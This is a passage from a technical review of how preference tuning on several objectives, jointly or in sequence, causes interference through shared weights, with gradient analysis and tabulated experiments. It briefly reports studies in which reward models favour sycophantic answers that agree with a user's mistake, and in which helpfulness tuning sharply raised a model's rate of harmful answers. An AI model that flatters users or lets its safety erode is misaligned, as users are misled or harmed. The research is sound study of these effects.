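The exact change in accuracy can have the opposite sign from the one the first-order law gives, because the exponential gives great weight to a few very high rewards. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct, each with a reward of 0.5. Of the wrong responses, 90% have a reward of 0.3 and 10% have a reward of 1. Wrong responses average 0.37, so the covariance between correctness and reward is positive, and a step of size 1 raises accuracy from 50% to 52.6%. A step of size 5 lowers it to 39.2%, because the few wrong responses with a reward of 1 then have almost half of the probability. A developer who checks only the covariance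 before optimising hard could therefore miss a loss of accuracy.

To test the direction of the effect, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each one, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then sampled several responses from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more responses made the selected answer more sycophantic on questions where agreement had the higher average reward, and less sycophantic on the others. This supports the law for competing criteria. But selecting among responses doesn't change any weights, so the test could not detect interference between prompts.

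The direction also depends on how strongly raters prefer one response, so a few comparisons in which nearly everyone prefers the truth can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses is the average log-odds that the agreeing one wins. Suppose the agreeing response wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds is about −0.09, so the learned reward favours correction on average.

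### Limits of the covariance law

Lu and Jiang report declines that the law does not predict. On a set of mathematics problems, for example, accuracy fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36, although its covariance was negative on almost none of the training prompts. They attribute such declines to the law covering only a single small step. They also suggest that training can stall at a poor compromise when the model assigns low probability to the best response, but the quantities in that argument require too much computation for modern models, so they offer it mainly as an explanation.

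The derivation also assumes the model can change its probabilities on each prompt independently, as the lookup table would. Real training changes weights that prompts share, so a change that improves one prompt's score can lower another's. An objective can therefore decline on some prompts even when the covariance is positive on all of them.

### Interference through shared weights

In the simplest case, a network layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If later training changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, the layer's output on an input from an old task changes by $\Delta Wx$. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) calls this change the interference activation. If it is zero at every layer for all of the old task's inputs, the network's outputs on that task do not change.

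For a single training input $x_A$ from task A, a gradient step changes the layer's weights by $\Delta W=-\epsilon\,\delta x_A^\top$, where $\epsilon$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The layer's output on an input $x_B$ from task B then changes by $-\epsilon\,\delta\,(x_A\cdot x_B)$. If both inputs have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, B's output moves 60% as far as A's, in the same direction. If the inputs are at right angles, B's output doesn't move. Any such change may help or hurt task B, depending on the output task B requires.

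To measure the effect on B's loss across the whole network, let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the two tasks' losses. A step on task A changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\epsilon g_A$. A Taylor expansion of B's loss around $\theta$ gives

$$L_B(\theta-\epsilon g_A)-L_B(\theta)=-\epsilon\,g_A\cdot g_B+\tfrac12\epsilon^2\,g_A^\top H_B\,g_A+\dots$$

where $H_B$ is the matrix of second derivatives of B's loss, which describes its curvature. For a small enough step, the first term dominates, so the change in B's loss is minus the step size times the inner product of the two gradients. A positive inner product means that training on A helps B, and a negative one means that it harms B. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the same first-order term and notes that A and B can be single examples, tasks or whole data sets.

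The inner product is the same if A and B change places, so to first order a step on B harms A as much as a step on A harms B. For this reason, *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) defines transfer and interference without regard to which task came first. Developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight. The effect on B then depends on the inner product of $g_B$ with the actual update, so the symmetry is no longer exact.

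For DPO, the inner product has a more specific form. Let $d_A$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l)$ for a preference pair from task A, which is the direction that most increases the model's preference for the better response. Differentiating the DPO loss gives $g_A=-\beta w_Ad_A$, where $w_A$ is large for pairs that the model still misorders. A step on pair A therefore changes the loss on pair B by about

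$$-\epsilon\,\beta^2\,w_A\,w_B\,(d_A\cdot d_B)$$

Only the last factor can make the update harmful. For example, safety pairs might favour brief refusals while coding pairs favour full explanations, and some weights might affect length on both kinds of prompt. The directions $d_A$ and $d_B$ may then conflict, even though a model could easily learn to be brief on safety prompts and thorough on coding prompts.

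A shared LoRA adapter makes it harder to change the model's behavior on one task without affecting another. A rank-1 adapter changes a layer's weights by $ba^\top$, so it moves the output for every input $x$ along the same direction $b$, by an amount $a\cdot x$. If safety prompts and coding prompts need changes in unrelated directions, a rank-1 adapter cannot provide both, but a rank-2 adapter can. Practical adapters have higher ranks, but their rank still limits the number of independent directions in which they can move the output. *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* (2026) argues that the low-rank constraint amplifies negative transfer, though its experiments use GLUE, a benchmark of labelled language-understanding tasks, rather than preference pairs.

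### Why nearly orthogonal gradients can still do harm

When two tasks' gradients are at right angles, their inner product is zero, which predicts no harm to first order. Several studies of reinforcement training report nearly orthogonal gradients or weight changes. Lu and Jiang measured cosine similarities near zero between their objectives, even though some objectives declined, and *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found nearly orthogonal weight changes across tasks. A near-zero cosine doesn't rule out harm, because the cosine ignores the lengths of the gradients and the first-order term ignores effects beyond one small step.

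Joint tuning can harm task B even when its gradient conflicts only slightly with task A's, if A's gradient is much longer. With equal weights, the model takes a small step of size $\epsilon$ against $g_A+g_B$, the sum of the two tasks' gradients, and B's loss changes by about $-\epsilon\,(\lVert g_B\rVert^2+g_A\cdot g_B)$. Suppose $g_A$ has length 100, $g_B$ has length 1, and the cosine between them is −0.05, an angle of about 93 degrees. B's own gradient lowers its loss by $\epsilon$, but A's raises it by $5\epsilon$, for a net increase of $4\epsilon$. In general, B's loss rises to first order if the cosine is below $-\lVert g_B\rVert/\lVert g_A\rVert$. Large differences in length do occur. *ASTOR* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues found severe gradient imbalance when they mixed tasks.

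A single cosine for the whole model can also hide conflicts in some of its parts. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that the conflict between chat and mathematics gradients varied substantially across modules. The overall inner product is the sum of the modules' inner products, so conflict in one module can cancel agreement in another. When they cancel completely, the update neither helps nor harms the other task to first order, although updating only the modules where the gradients agree would have helped it.

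Curvature can make an update harmful to a task even when the tasks' gradients are at right angles. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) proves that making an update orthogonal to an old task's gradient removes the first-order change in that task's loss but leaves a remainder of order $\epsilon^2$, which can be large if another task dominates the update. If the gradients again have lengths 100 and 1, but now have a cosine of zero, and the curvature of B's loss is 1 in the direction of the update, then at a learning rate of 0.001 the first-order effect lowers B's loss by 0.001 while curvature raises it by about 0.005. Yu and colleagues warned about this combination of a dominant gradient and high curvature.

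The DPO loss is itself curved, so equal drops in a pair's scaled gap $\beta[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]$ can raise the loss by different amounts. If the gap falls from 3 to 2, the loss rises by only 0.08. If it falls from 0 to −1, the loss rises by 0.62, about eight times as much. Early damage to a pair that the model orders correctly therefore barely shows in the loss.

Small effects also add up over many steps. Suppose task B is fully trained, so its gradient is zero, and so is that gradient's inner product with any other. Let B's loss be $50w^2$, where $w$ is how far one weight has moved from its best value, and suppose every step on task A moves that weight by 0.001 in the same direction. The first step adds 0.00005 to B's loss, which would be impossible to see among the noise of ordinary training. After 100 steps, $w$ is 0.1 and the added loss is 0.5, which is 10,000 times the increase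 from the first step.

Once the weight moves, B's gradient is no longer zero and opposes further drift. In joint tuning, the batches still include B's examples, so this gradient pushes the weight back towards its best value for B. In sequential tuning on A alone, the batches contain none of B's examples, and nothing in A's loss opposes the drift.

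## What happens when one model is tuned on several kinds of preference at once?

Even when every task stays in the training data, objectives can conflict over the same answer, and one task can dominate the updates to shared weights. Researchers have tested both cases, and some have found that joint tuning helps.

### Three objectives for the same answer

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang tested competing objectives on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. A program scored each answer 0 or 1 for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. An answer was accurate if its final result matched the reference, and clear if it marked its final result and showed its steps, for example with a numbered list or words such as "first" and "then". It was concise if it was shorter than the average of all the answers the model had written in training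 so far. That average falls as answers get shorter, so the model has to keep shortening them to earn the conciseness reward.

They compared ten ways of combining the three rewards: a plain sum with equal weights, eight other established methods (including GradNorm and MGDA), and their own method, COVER. They used each to tune three models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, for a total of 30 runs. Two of the models are from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, and the third is from its successor, Qwen3.

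Lu and Jiang count an objective as suffering interference only if it falls from its peak by more than 15% of its range. Models trained on accuracy alone lost at most 11% of their accuracy range, while models trained on all three objectives lost 23–45%. Lu and Jiang chose the threshold after seeing these results, but any value between 11% and 23% would have separated the two groups.

Of the 30 runs, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that declined. Eighteen of the 19 were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives, one failed to learn the task, and one, equal weighting, caused interference. With GRPO as the training algorithm, 21 of 30 runs showed interference, and again all but one were on Qwen2.5 models. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the method of combining the rewards.

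Accuracy might also fall because reinforcement learning is unstable even with a single objective. To check this, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each objective alone for the same number of steps. They averaged the end-of-training scores over three seeds.

| Trained on | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 1.000 | 989 |
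| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

The jointly tuned model reached an accuracy of 0.359, against the accuracy specialist's 0.535, so it retained 67% of the specialist's score and 66% of its gain. The joint model saw at least as many mathematics problems as the specialist, because every answer received all three scores. Early in training the two models were close, at 0.47 and 0.51. The specialist later fell by 0.059 from its peak and the joint model by 0.141, so instability could explain some of the joint model's decline but probably not most.

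The same joint model did slightly better on clarity than the clarity specialist. Accuracy and clarity seem compatible, since training on accuracy alone also raised clarity from 0.030 to 0.893. The conciseness objective is more likely to have hurt accuracy. A model trained only to be concise wrote two-token answers and solved nothing, and the joint model's answers were less than a quarter as long as the accuracy specialist's. These shorter answers may have left out working that the model needed to reach the right result.

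The models that lost accuracy also tended to end up with shorter answers than those that did not. Four models with seven to eight billion parameters lost accuracy as their answers shrank to about 100 tokens; Ministral-8B, for instance, fell from 0.74 to 0.51. Qwen3-8B's answers shrank only from about 1,900 tokens to 650, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.31 to 0.80. When equal weighting harmed Qwen3-1.7B, its answers had shrunk to about 210 tokens. This is only a correlation, and the accuracy-only comparison covers just one model, so unstable training could explain some of the decline at the larger sizes.

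### Code, summaries and the choice of rewards

Lu and Jiang repeated the experiment with equal weights on other kinds of prompt. Each result in the table comes from a single run with conciseness as an additional objective. The runs used an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for three of the four data sets and the base version for the school mathematics problems.

| Data set | Objective | Start | End |
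|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short programs) | Passes all tests | 0.565 | 0.424 |
| XSum (news summaries) | Coverage | 0.241 | 0.054 |
| XSum | Faithfulness | 0.155 | 0.794 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Accuracy | 0.080 | 0.848 |
| GSM8K | Clarity | 0.060 | 1.000 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | Harmlessness | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 0.390 | 0.717 |

The programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and fewer of them worked. The summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. Coverage measures how much of a reference summary's wording the model reproduces, and faithfulness measures how much of the model's wording appears in the reference. A four-token summary can therefore score well on faithfulness while leaving out almost everything. The conflict is between the two rewards, so a model that only summarised news would face it too.

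The three objectives did not interfere with each other on the school mathematics problems, although they were the same as on MATH-500. These problems are easier, and a short answer may be enough to solve them. The safety result is less reassuring than it looks because the harmlessness score was unlikely to detect a conflict between safety and helpfulness. The score comes from a classifier that detects toxic language rather than help with a dangerous request, and it was already 0.999 before training, which left almost no room for improvement.

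Changing the reward weights can move the harm from one objective to another. On IFEval, Lu and Jiang rewarded instruction following, conciseness and "helpfulness", which they measured by counting words up to a limit of 150. When they raised the weight on helpfulness from 33% to 45%, its score rose from 0.715 to 0.954, but the instruction-following score fell from 0.693 to 0.626.

The toxicity classifier supplies one of these rewards and fixed rules supply the rest, so none of them is a human preference. Lu and Jiang avoided learned preference models and judge models because errors in those models' scores would add noise. They used length as a stand-in for helpfulness because earlier research had found that most reward gains in helpfulness training came from longer responses. The experiments are good evidence that objectives can compete during joint tuning, but weaker evidence of how much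 harm human preferences would cause. Someone comparing two summaries, for example, would probably not choose the four-token one just for being shorter.

### Helpful and harmless pairs in one data set

*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) reports an early test with preference pairs. The study tuned Mistral-7b, an open model, and its instruction-tuned version on BeaverTails, a data set with labels for harmless and helpful responses. Some runs used only the harmless preferences, some only the helpful ones, and some a mixture. The study tried both DPO and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good responses without comparing them with bad ones.

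The clearest effect was on toxicity. A separate model scored the tuned models' replies to the 1,000 most severe prompts in a toxicity test, with higher scores for less toxic replies. For the instruction-tuned Mistral, the scores were:

| Training data | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.273 | 1.273 |
| Harmless only | 1.981 | 3.520 |
| Helpful only | 1.145 | 2.170 |
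| Harmless and helpful | 0.991 | −0.025 |

Each kind of preference improved the DPO score when used alone, but mixing them lowered it below the starting score. Less training on each kind of pair could explain a smaller improvement but not, by itself, a decline. The study suggests, but did not test, that similar prompts came with conflicting preferences, which would make this a case of competing objectives.

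The study concludes that DPO is more sensitive to mixing than supervised fine-tuning. On the instruction-tuned model, the mixed DPO run scored 3.5 points below the harmlessness specialist, while the gap for supervised training was 1.0 points. But the two methods also used different learning rates and adapter ranks (16 for DPO and 64 for supervised training). A lower-rank adapter has less capacity to learn two tasks separately, so the difference may not come from DPO itself.

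The other results weaken the case further. On two tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, the mixed DPO model was at most 1.8 percentage points below either specialist, and on MMLU it scored between them. On the original Mistral-7b, DPO with helpful data alone reduced the toxicity score to −9.375, and the mixture reduced it only slightly further, to −9.419. The study ran five seeds for every experiment, but its table of mixtures gives no measure of spread.

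Later results for mixing are more favourable. Corrado and colleagues used DPO to train a joint model on helpfulness and safety data, sampled equally, and it kept most of the gains of both specialist models. Mixing the two kinds of data under DPO therefore does not always ruin a model, at least when the developer balances them.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, give a reason to expect DPO to cause less interference than supervised training. The two responses in a pair often share many tokens, especially near the beginning. DPO subtracts one response's gradient from the other's, so the contributions from those tokens cancel. The remaining gradient should be concentrated in the weights that distinguish the responses. In models from 124 million to nine billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries in the DPO gradients were close to zero.

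If two tasks rely on different weights, such sparse updates should rarely interfere with each other. Sasaki and Sato tested this on two small GPT-2 models, using helpful and harmless pairs from the HH-RLHF data set. They measured the inner product between the weight change from one task and the gradients of preference pairs from the other. This product was 11 to 35 times smaller for DPO than for supervised fine-tuning.

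The two experiments measured different things, so this finding may not contradict the 2024 study. Sasaki and Sato trained the tasks separately and estimated how far one update would shift the model's preferences on the other task's pairs. The 2024 study trained on both kinds of data together and scored responses written by a much larger model. A small inner product also rules out only the first-order effect of a small change. To find out which method suffers more from mixing, researchers would need to tune the same model on both kinds of data together, once with each method, using adapters of the same rank, and score the responses the tuned models write.

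### A model that answers questions and draws

Helpfulness and harmlessness can both apply to the same response, so it is hard to tell whether negative transfer comes from competing objectives or from shared weights. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (Rao and Rachuri, 2026) separates these causes more cleanly by applying DPO to Janus-Pro, a model that can both answer questions about images and generate images from descriptions. No response has to satisfy both tasks, because one requires text and the other an image. But both tasks use the same language model, to which Rao and Rachuri added a rank-64 LoRA adapter.

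The question-answering task, which the paper calls understanding, had 1,300 preference pairs. For each pair, Janus-Pro wrote two answers to a question about a photograph, and a program labeled the answer closer to human-written captions of the photograph as preferred. The drawing task had 288 pairs, each with a real photograph as the preferred image and Janus-Pro's drawing from the same caption as the rejected one. Both sets have the format of preference data, but no person compared the two responses in each pair.

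The table shows changes from the starting model, averaged over three seeds. The understanding score runs from 0 to 6 and reflects how much of the captions' content an answer mentions. The drawing score uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to measure how closely a picture matches its description.

| Training | Understanding, 7B | Drawing, 7B | Understanding, 1B | Drawing, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
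| Starting score | 2.490 | 26.870 | 2.565 | 25.099 |
| Understanding only | +0.26 | −0.05 | +0.38 | −0.25 |
| Drawing only | +0.01 | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.97 |
| Joint, equal weights | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.15 | −0.46 |
| Joint, PCGrad | +0.02 | −0.15 | +0.13 | −0.48 |
| Joint, weights from gradient lengths | +0.01 | +0.15 | +0.18 | −0.71 |
| Joint, weights from token counts | +0.04 | −0.18 | +0.17 | −0.69 |
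| Joint, fixed weights of 0.93 and 0.07 | +0.03 | −0.13 | +0.16 | −0.65 |

On the seven-billion-parameter model, DPO on understanding alone raised the understanding score by 0.263. Joint DPO with equal weights on the two tasks instead lowered it by 0.01, eliminating the gain. The one-billion-parameter model kept about 39% of its gain with joint DPO.

### Why the drawing task dominated

Rao and Rachuri compared the two tasks' gradients on 200 small batches before training. In the larger model, the average cosine similarity was −0.0001, so the gradients were almost exactly at right angles. As a control, they also compared batches from the same task. The average similarity was 0.040 for understanding and 0.006 for drawing. Both values are small but significantly higher than the value between tasks, so measurement noise alone does not explain why that value was near zero.

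The drawing gradient, however, was about 14 times as long as the gradient for written answers in the larger model and 11 times as long in the smaller one. Most of the difference comes from the number of tokens. DPO sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, and Janus-Pro draws a picture as 576 tokens, while a written answer has about 30 to 100. With an average answer of 65 tokens, the sum for a picture has about nine times as many terms. Rao and Rachuri suggest that larger gradients per token account for the rest.

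When two tasks' gradients are at right angles, plain gradient descent adds them, and each task's loss falls as fast, to first order, as it would alone, even if one gradient is much longer. The difference in length does harm when something limits the size of the combined update. In this experiment, the training procedure shortened any gradient longer than 1 to length 1. If the understanding gradient has length 1 and the drawing gradient has length 14, their sum has a length of about 14, and shortening it reduces the understanding part to about 0.07. The optimiser, a version of Adam, has a similar effect, because it takes smaller steps on weights whose recent gradients have been large.

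The large gradient from drawing also did little to improve drawing. A model that cannot distinguish the two responses in a pair has a DPO loss of about 0.693 (ln 2). Training on drawing alone ended with a loss of 0.691, compared with 0.219 for understanding alone. In joint tuning, most of each update therefore came from a task on which the model was learning almost nothing.

Rao and Rachuri corrected the imbalance by giving understanding a larger weight. One version follows GradNorm and resets the weights every 50 steps so that both contributions have equal length. With lengths of 1 and 14, the weights should be 14/15 and 1/15, or about 0.93 and 0.07, and the measured weights settled almost exactly there. A simpler version divides 576 by the total number of tokens in a picture and an answer, which gives understanding a weight of about 0.92. PCGrad left the imbalance in place because there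 was almost no conflict for it to remove.

Reweighting recovered little of the lost gain in understanding. In the larger model, the three reweighted runs improved understanding by between 0.01 and 0.04, at most 16% of the specialist's gain, and none of these improvements was statistically significant. If gradient length were the whole problem, equalising the lengths should have recovered much more. Two equally long gradients at right angles are each about 71% as long as their sum, so understanding would no longer be a small part of the update. Rao and Rachuri's correction therefore leaves most of the lost gain unexplained, although they call the imbalance the dominant cause of interference.

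Reweighting seems to have been worse for the smaller model's drawing. Its score fell by 0.65 to 0.71 with reweighting and by 0.46 with equal weights. Rao and Rachuri suggest that the stronger updates from the understanding task disturbed a model with little spare capacity. But training on drawing alone lowered the score even more, by 0.97, so the drop under joint tuning does not show that the understanding updates caused it.

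### Separate and interpolated adapters

For comparison, Rao and Rachuri trained a separate adapter for each task and assumed that the system always picks the right one. By construction, this arrangement keeps both the full understanding gain of 0.26 and the drawing adapter's loss of 0.13.

They also blended the two adapters into one. An equal blend lowered the larger model's understanding score by 0.01. A blend with 70% of the weight on the understanding adapter raised it by 0.03, and one with 30% lowered it by 0.03. The equal blend lost the understanding gain even though the drawing adapter had barely changed the model's behaviour, and the method of blending may be partly responsible. Their formula averages the adapters' parameters. If this means averaging the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately, an equal blend multiplies the understanding adapter's product $BA$ by one quarter rather than one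 half. The equal blend's drawing score is not comparable with the other drawing results because it came from fewer images and a more random way of generating them.

### How strong is the Janus-Pro evidence?

The gain in understanding is uncertain. Its p-value was 0.005, but Rao and Rachuri compared nine methods on three measures, and the usual Bonferroni correction for that many tests requires a value below 0.0019. Longer answers accounted for 42% of the gain. Removing the parts of the score that reward length left an improvement of 0.15. On VQAv2, a standard test with short answers, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.4%, a difference of about four questions in 500.

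The gap of about 0.27 points between the understanding specialist and the joint model is easier to trust than either p-value suggests, because each method's scores varied by only 0.02 to 0.04 between seeds. But the test set had only 200 questions, and its score depends on the wording of captions rather than on what users prefer.

DPO did not improve drawing even when it was the only task, so joint tuning had no drawing gain to lose. Rao and Rachuri also tried 153 pairs in which both images came from the model, and the score fell by 0.16. They argue that separate visual tokens carry too little information about the quality of a whole picture for DPO to learn from, and that more pairs of this kind would not help. But they tested no more than 288 pairs, and human judgements might provide a clearer signal. The study shows that an ineffective second task can erase another task's gain, but not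 what would happen if both tasks could improve.

### When joint training helps

Some jointly tuned models beat a specialist on one objective but fall behind on another. Lu and Jiang's joint model beat a specialist on clarity, and Corrado and colleagues' equally sampled model beat one on IFEval. Other studies have found more general benefits.

Yan, Li and colleagues (*Task Preference Optimization*, 2025) trained models that handle images and video on several detailed visual tasks at once. Individual tasks improved more than with single-task training, which is the opposite of negative transfer. The models' overall multimodal performance also rose by 14.6%, but that figure compares them with baseline models rather than specialists, so it does not measure how much the tasks helped each other.

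Despite the name, the "preferences" in this method are labels from visual tasks, not choices between two responses. Special task tokens connect the main model to a separate output component for each kind of task, so the tasks share only part of the system. The precise labels and separate components may both have helped. The result is closer to ordinary multi-task learning than to preference tuning, but it does show that adding visual tasks to a language model need not cause the kind of loss seen in Janus-Pro.

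Reinforcement learning on several domains has produced mixed results. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a model trained only on mathematics with one trained on several domains. Each model attempted each of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 mathematics competition 64 times. The multi-domain model did better on 16 problems, worse on 11, and the same on three. Its average accuracy was higher, which the study attributes to training in one reasoning domain improving performance in others.

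The result is weak evidence of a general benefit. If joint training made no difference on average, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 11 would occur about 44% of the time. But training on other domains did change which problems the model solved, so a small average difference could result from larger gains and losses on particular prompts that partly cancel out.

*One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports a less favourable result with GRPO. Its jointly trained model falls clearly short of single-domain models in mathematics, chat and instruction following, with a smaller gap in code. The two studies' mathematics results may differ because the studies mix different domains. Learning to write a good chat reply may help less with a mathematics problem than learning another kind of reasoning would. A direct test would have to change the mixture while keeping the model and the amount of training the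 same.

In a controlled experiment, *One Step, One Lead* also tests whether gradients could warn a developer about such losses. The tasks' gradients had a positive cosine similarity in nine of 16 repetitions, which should mean that a small step on one task helps the other. Some of those nine updates still did substantial damage. A developer relying on the gradients would have missed this damage, but a comparison with a single-domain model could have revealed it.

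## Does later preference tuning undo earlier gains?

When a new round of preference tuning includes none of the earlier preference pairs, nothing in its loss preserves what the model learned from them. The new round can also damage abilities such as arithmetic, which the preference data may never have covered.

### Two objectives in both orders

Bhandari and colleagues used DPO to tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one objective and then another. They tried both orders on four data sets, training a rank-32 LoRA adapter throughout. Their accuracy measure compares how strongly the tuned and original models favour the preferred response, so 50% means no net change, not that the model picks the better response half the time.

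| Data set | First objective | Accuracy after stage 1 (%) | Accuracy after stage 2 (%) | Second objective | Accuracy after stage 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 67.0 | 61.4 | Helpfulness | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 66.1 | 55.4 | Harmlessness | 59.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 86.1 | 80.1 | Coherence | 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 66.0 | 57.0 | Verbosity | 83.9 |
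| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.6 | 95.9 | Helpfulness | 58.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 67.3 | 57.4 | Harmlessness | 95.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 85.1 | 87.8 | Honesty | 86.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 82.4 | 84.1 | Instruction following | 87.9 |

On HH-RLHF, helpfulness training removed about a third of the earlier gain in harmlessness. When the order was reversed, harmlessness training removed about two-thirds of the earlier gain in helpfulness. The two halves of this data set share less than 1% of their prompts, and no pair appears in both with opposite labels. The losses therefore probably came through shared weights rather than from contradictory labels.

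Harmlessness gains persisted on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the training signal is much stronger because many pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer. On UltraFeedback, later training on honesty improved instruction following, the first objective. These two objectives overlap heavily, since training on instruction following alone had already raised honesty accuracy to 84.3%.

The order of training made surprisingly little difference, with the two orders ending within four points of each other on every objective. On HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness first gave slightly higher scores on both objectives, so the most recent objective had no clear advantage. Bhandari and colleagues list only one random seed and used at most 1,000 test pairs per objective, so these gaps could be due to chance.

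Some of the shortfall may come from trouble satisfying both objectives in any order, rather than from forgetting. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness reached 67.3% when the model learned it first but only 58.7% when the model learned it second, although no later training could have erased it. A joint run on the same pairs would help separate these explanations, but Bhandari and colleagues did not include one. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) compares sequential and joint tuning on a Llama 3 model. Sequential tuning gave a helpfulness win rate of 34–46%, below the starting model's 50%, while joint tuning gave about 53–54%. Safety stayed above 97.5% with both.

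### Pairs that move in opposite directions

The average margin measures how much more the tuned model favours preferred responses than the original model did, but it can hide large changes in individual pairs. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness accuracy fell by 9.9 points even though the average margin doubled from 0.62 to 1.23. Some pairs must have gained a great deal while others fell below the original model's level.

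Bhandari and colleagues also measured each pair's margin, the average log-probability per token of the better response minus that of the worse one, before and after the second stage. On HH-RLHF, the margin grew for 47.5% of the harmlessness pairs after helpfulness training, although harmlessness accuracy fell. When harmlessness training came second, the quarter of helpfulness pairs with the largest margins after the first stage lost the most, while the quarter with the smallest margins hardly changed. This is less worrying than the same loss among close pairs, because a large margin can shrink without the model favouring the worse response. On UltraFeedback, the pairs with the largest margins gained the most.

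### What the gradients rule out

Bhandari and colleagues tested whether the second objective pushed the weights directly against the first. They compared the second stage's gradient with the first objective's gradient on a fixed batch, at five to eight points in each run. The average cosine similarity stayed between −0.007 and +0.028, so the two gradients were always nearly perpendicular.

The near-zero cosines on HH-RLHF make strong, sustained opposition in the adapter weights unlikely, but they do not rule out interference. A slightly negative cosine can still do harm if one gradient is much longer than the other, and small effects can build up over hundreds of steps. The measurement also failed to distinguish harm from help, since the cosines were similar on UltraFeedback (+0.004 and −0.001), where the objectives clearly helped each other. Noise from small batches may explain this. In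 Rao and Rachuri's experiment, even two batches from the same task had an average cosine of 0.04 or less.

Bhandari and colleagues also found that the second stage moved the adapter by only 5–16% of its length, at right angles to its previous direction. But the adapter's length was about 49 in every run, whatever the data, which suggests that most of it came from the random values LoRA initially gives one of its two matrices. If so, the change could be much larger relative to what the adapter had learned. Tuning all the model's weights might also have different effects from tuning an adapter.

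In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct with DPO on the helpfulness rankings in PKU-SafeRLHF, then tested it on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The share of requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 7.5% to 57.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose only from 13.8% to 14.7%.

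Bhandari and colleagues found the opposite on fixed pairs, where helpfulness training on the same data set raised the harmlessness accuracy of a closely related Llama model to 73.5%. The two studies used different models and may have selected pairs differently, but scores on fixed responses are clearly not enough to show that earlier safety training has survived.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is a loss of general ability relative to the starting model, rather than to a specialist. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found such losses when they tuned GPT-3 with RLHF to produce InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. They then mixed updates on the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. This reduced the losses on every data set they tested, but the model still scored below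 GPT-3 in translation and on two reading tests, DROP and SQuADv2. A stronger Kullback–Leibler penalty did not fully restore the reading scores and substantially lowered the reward.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked the tax during training on a model with three billion parameters. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension declined steadily, while common-sense reasoning improved before it fell. They compared several remedies, including early stopping, LoRA and penalties on changes to the weights. The remedies reduced the tax but also gave up some reward. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others:

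$$\theta_{\text{average}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\theta$ is the tuned one, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the change to keep. One reason this might work is that damage to an old ability may grow with the square of the distance from the starting weights. Keeping half the change would then leave only a quarter of the damage, while the reward may keep about half its gain. Lin and colleagues give a different explanation, that the two models rely on partly different features and the averaged model can use both.

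Harmon and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting. They counted the questions a model answered correctly only before training separately from those it answered correctly only afterwards. If a model loses ten correct answers and gains twelve on a test of 100 questions, its accuracy rises by two points even though it has forgotten something. By this measure, supervised and reinforcement training of base models caused low to moderate forgetting overall, and moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic.

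### How large is the tax in recent models?

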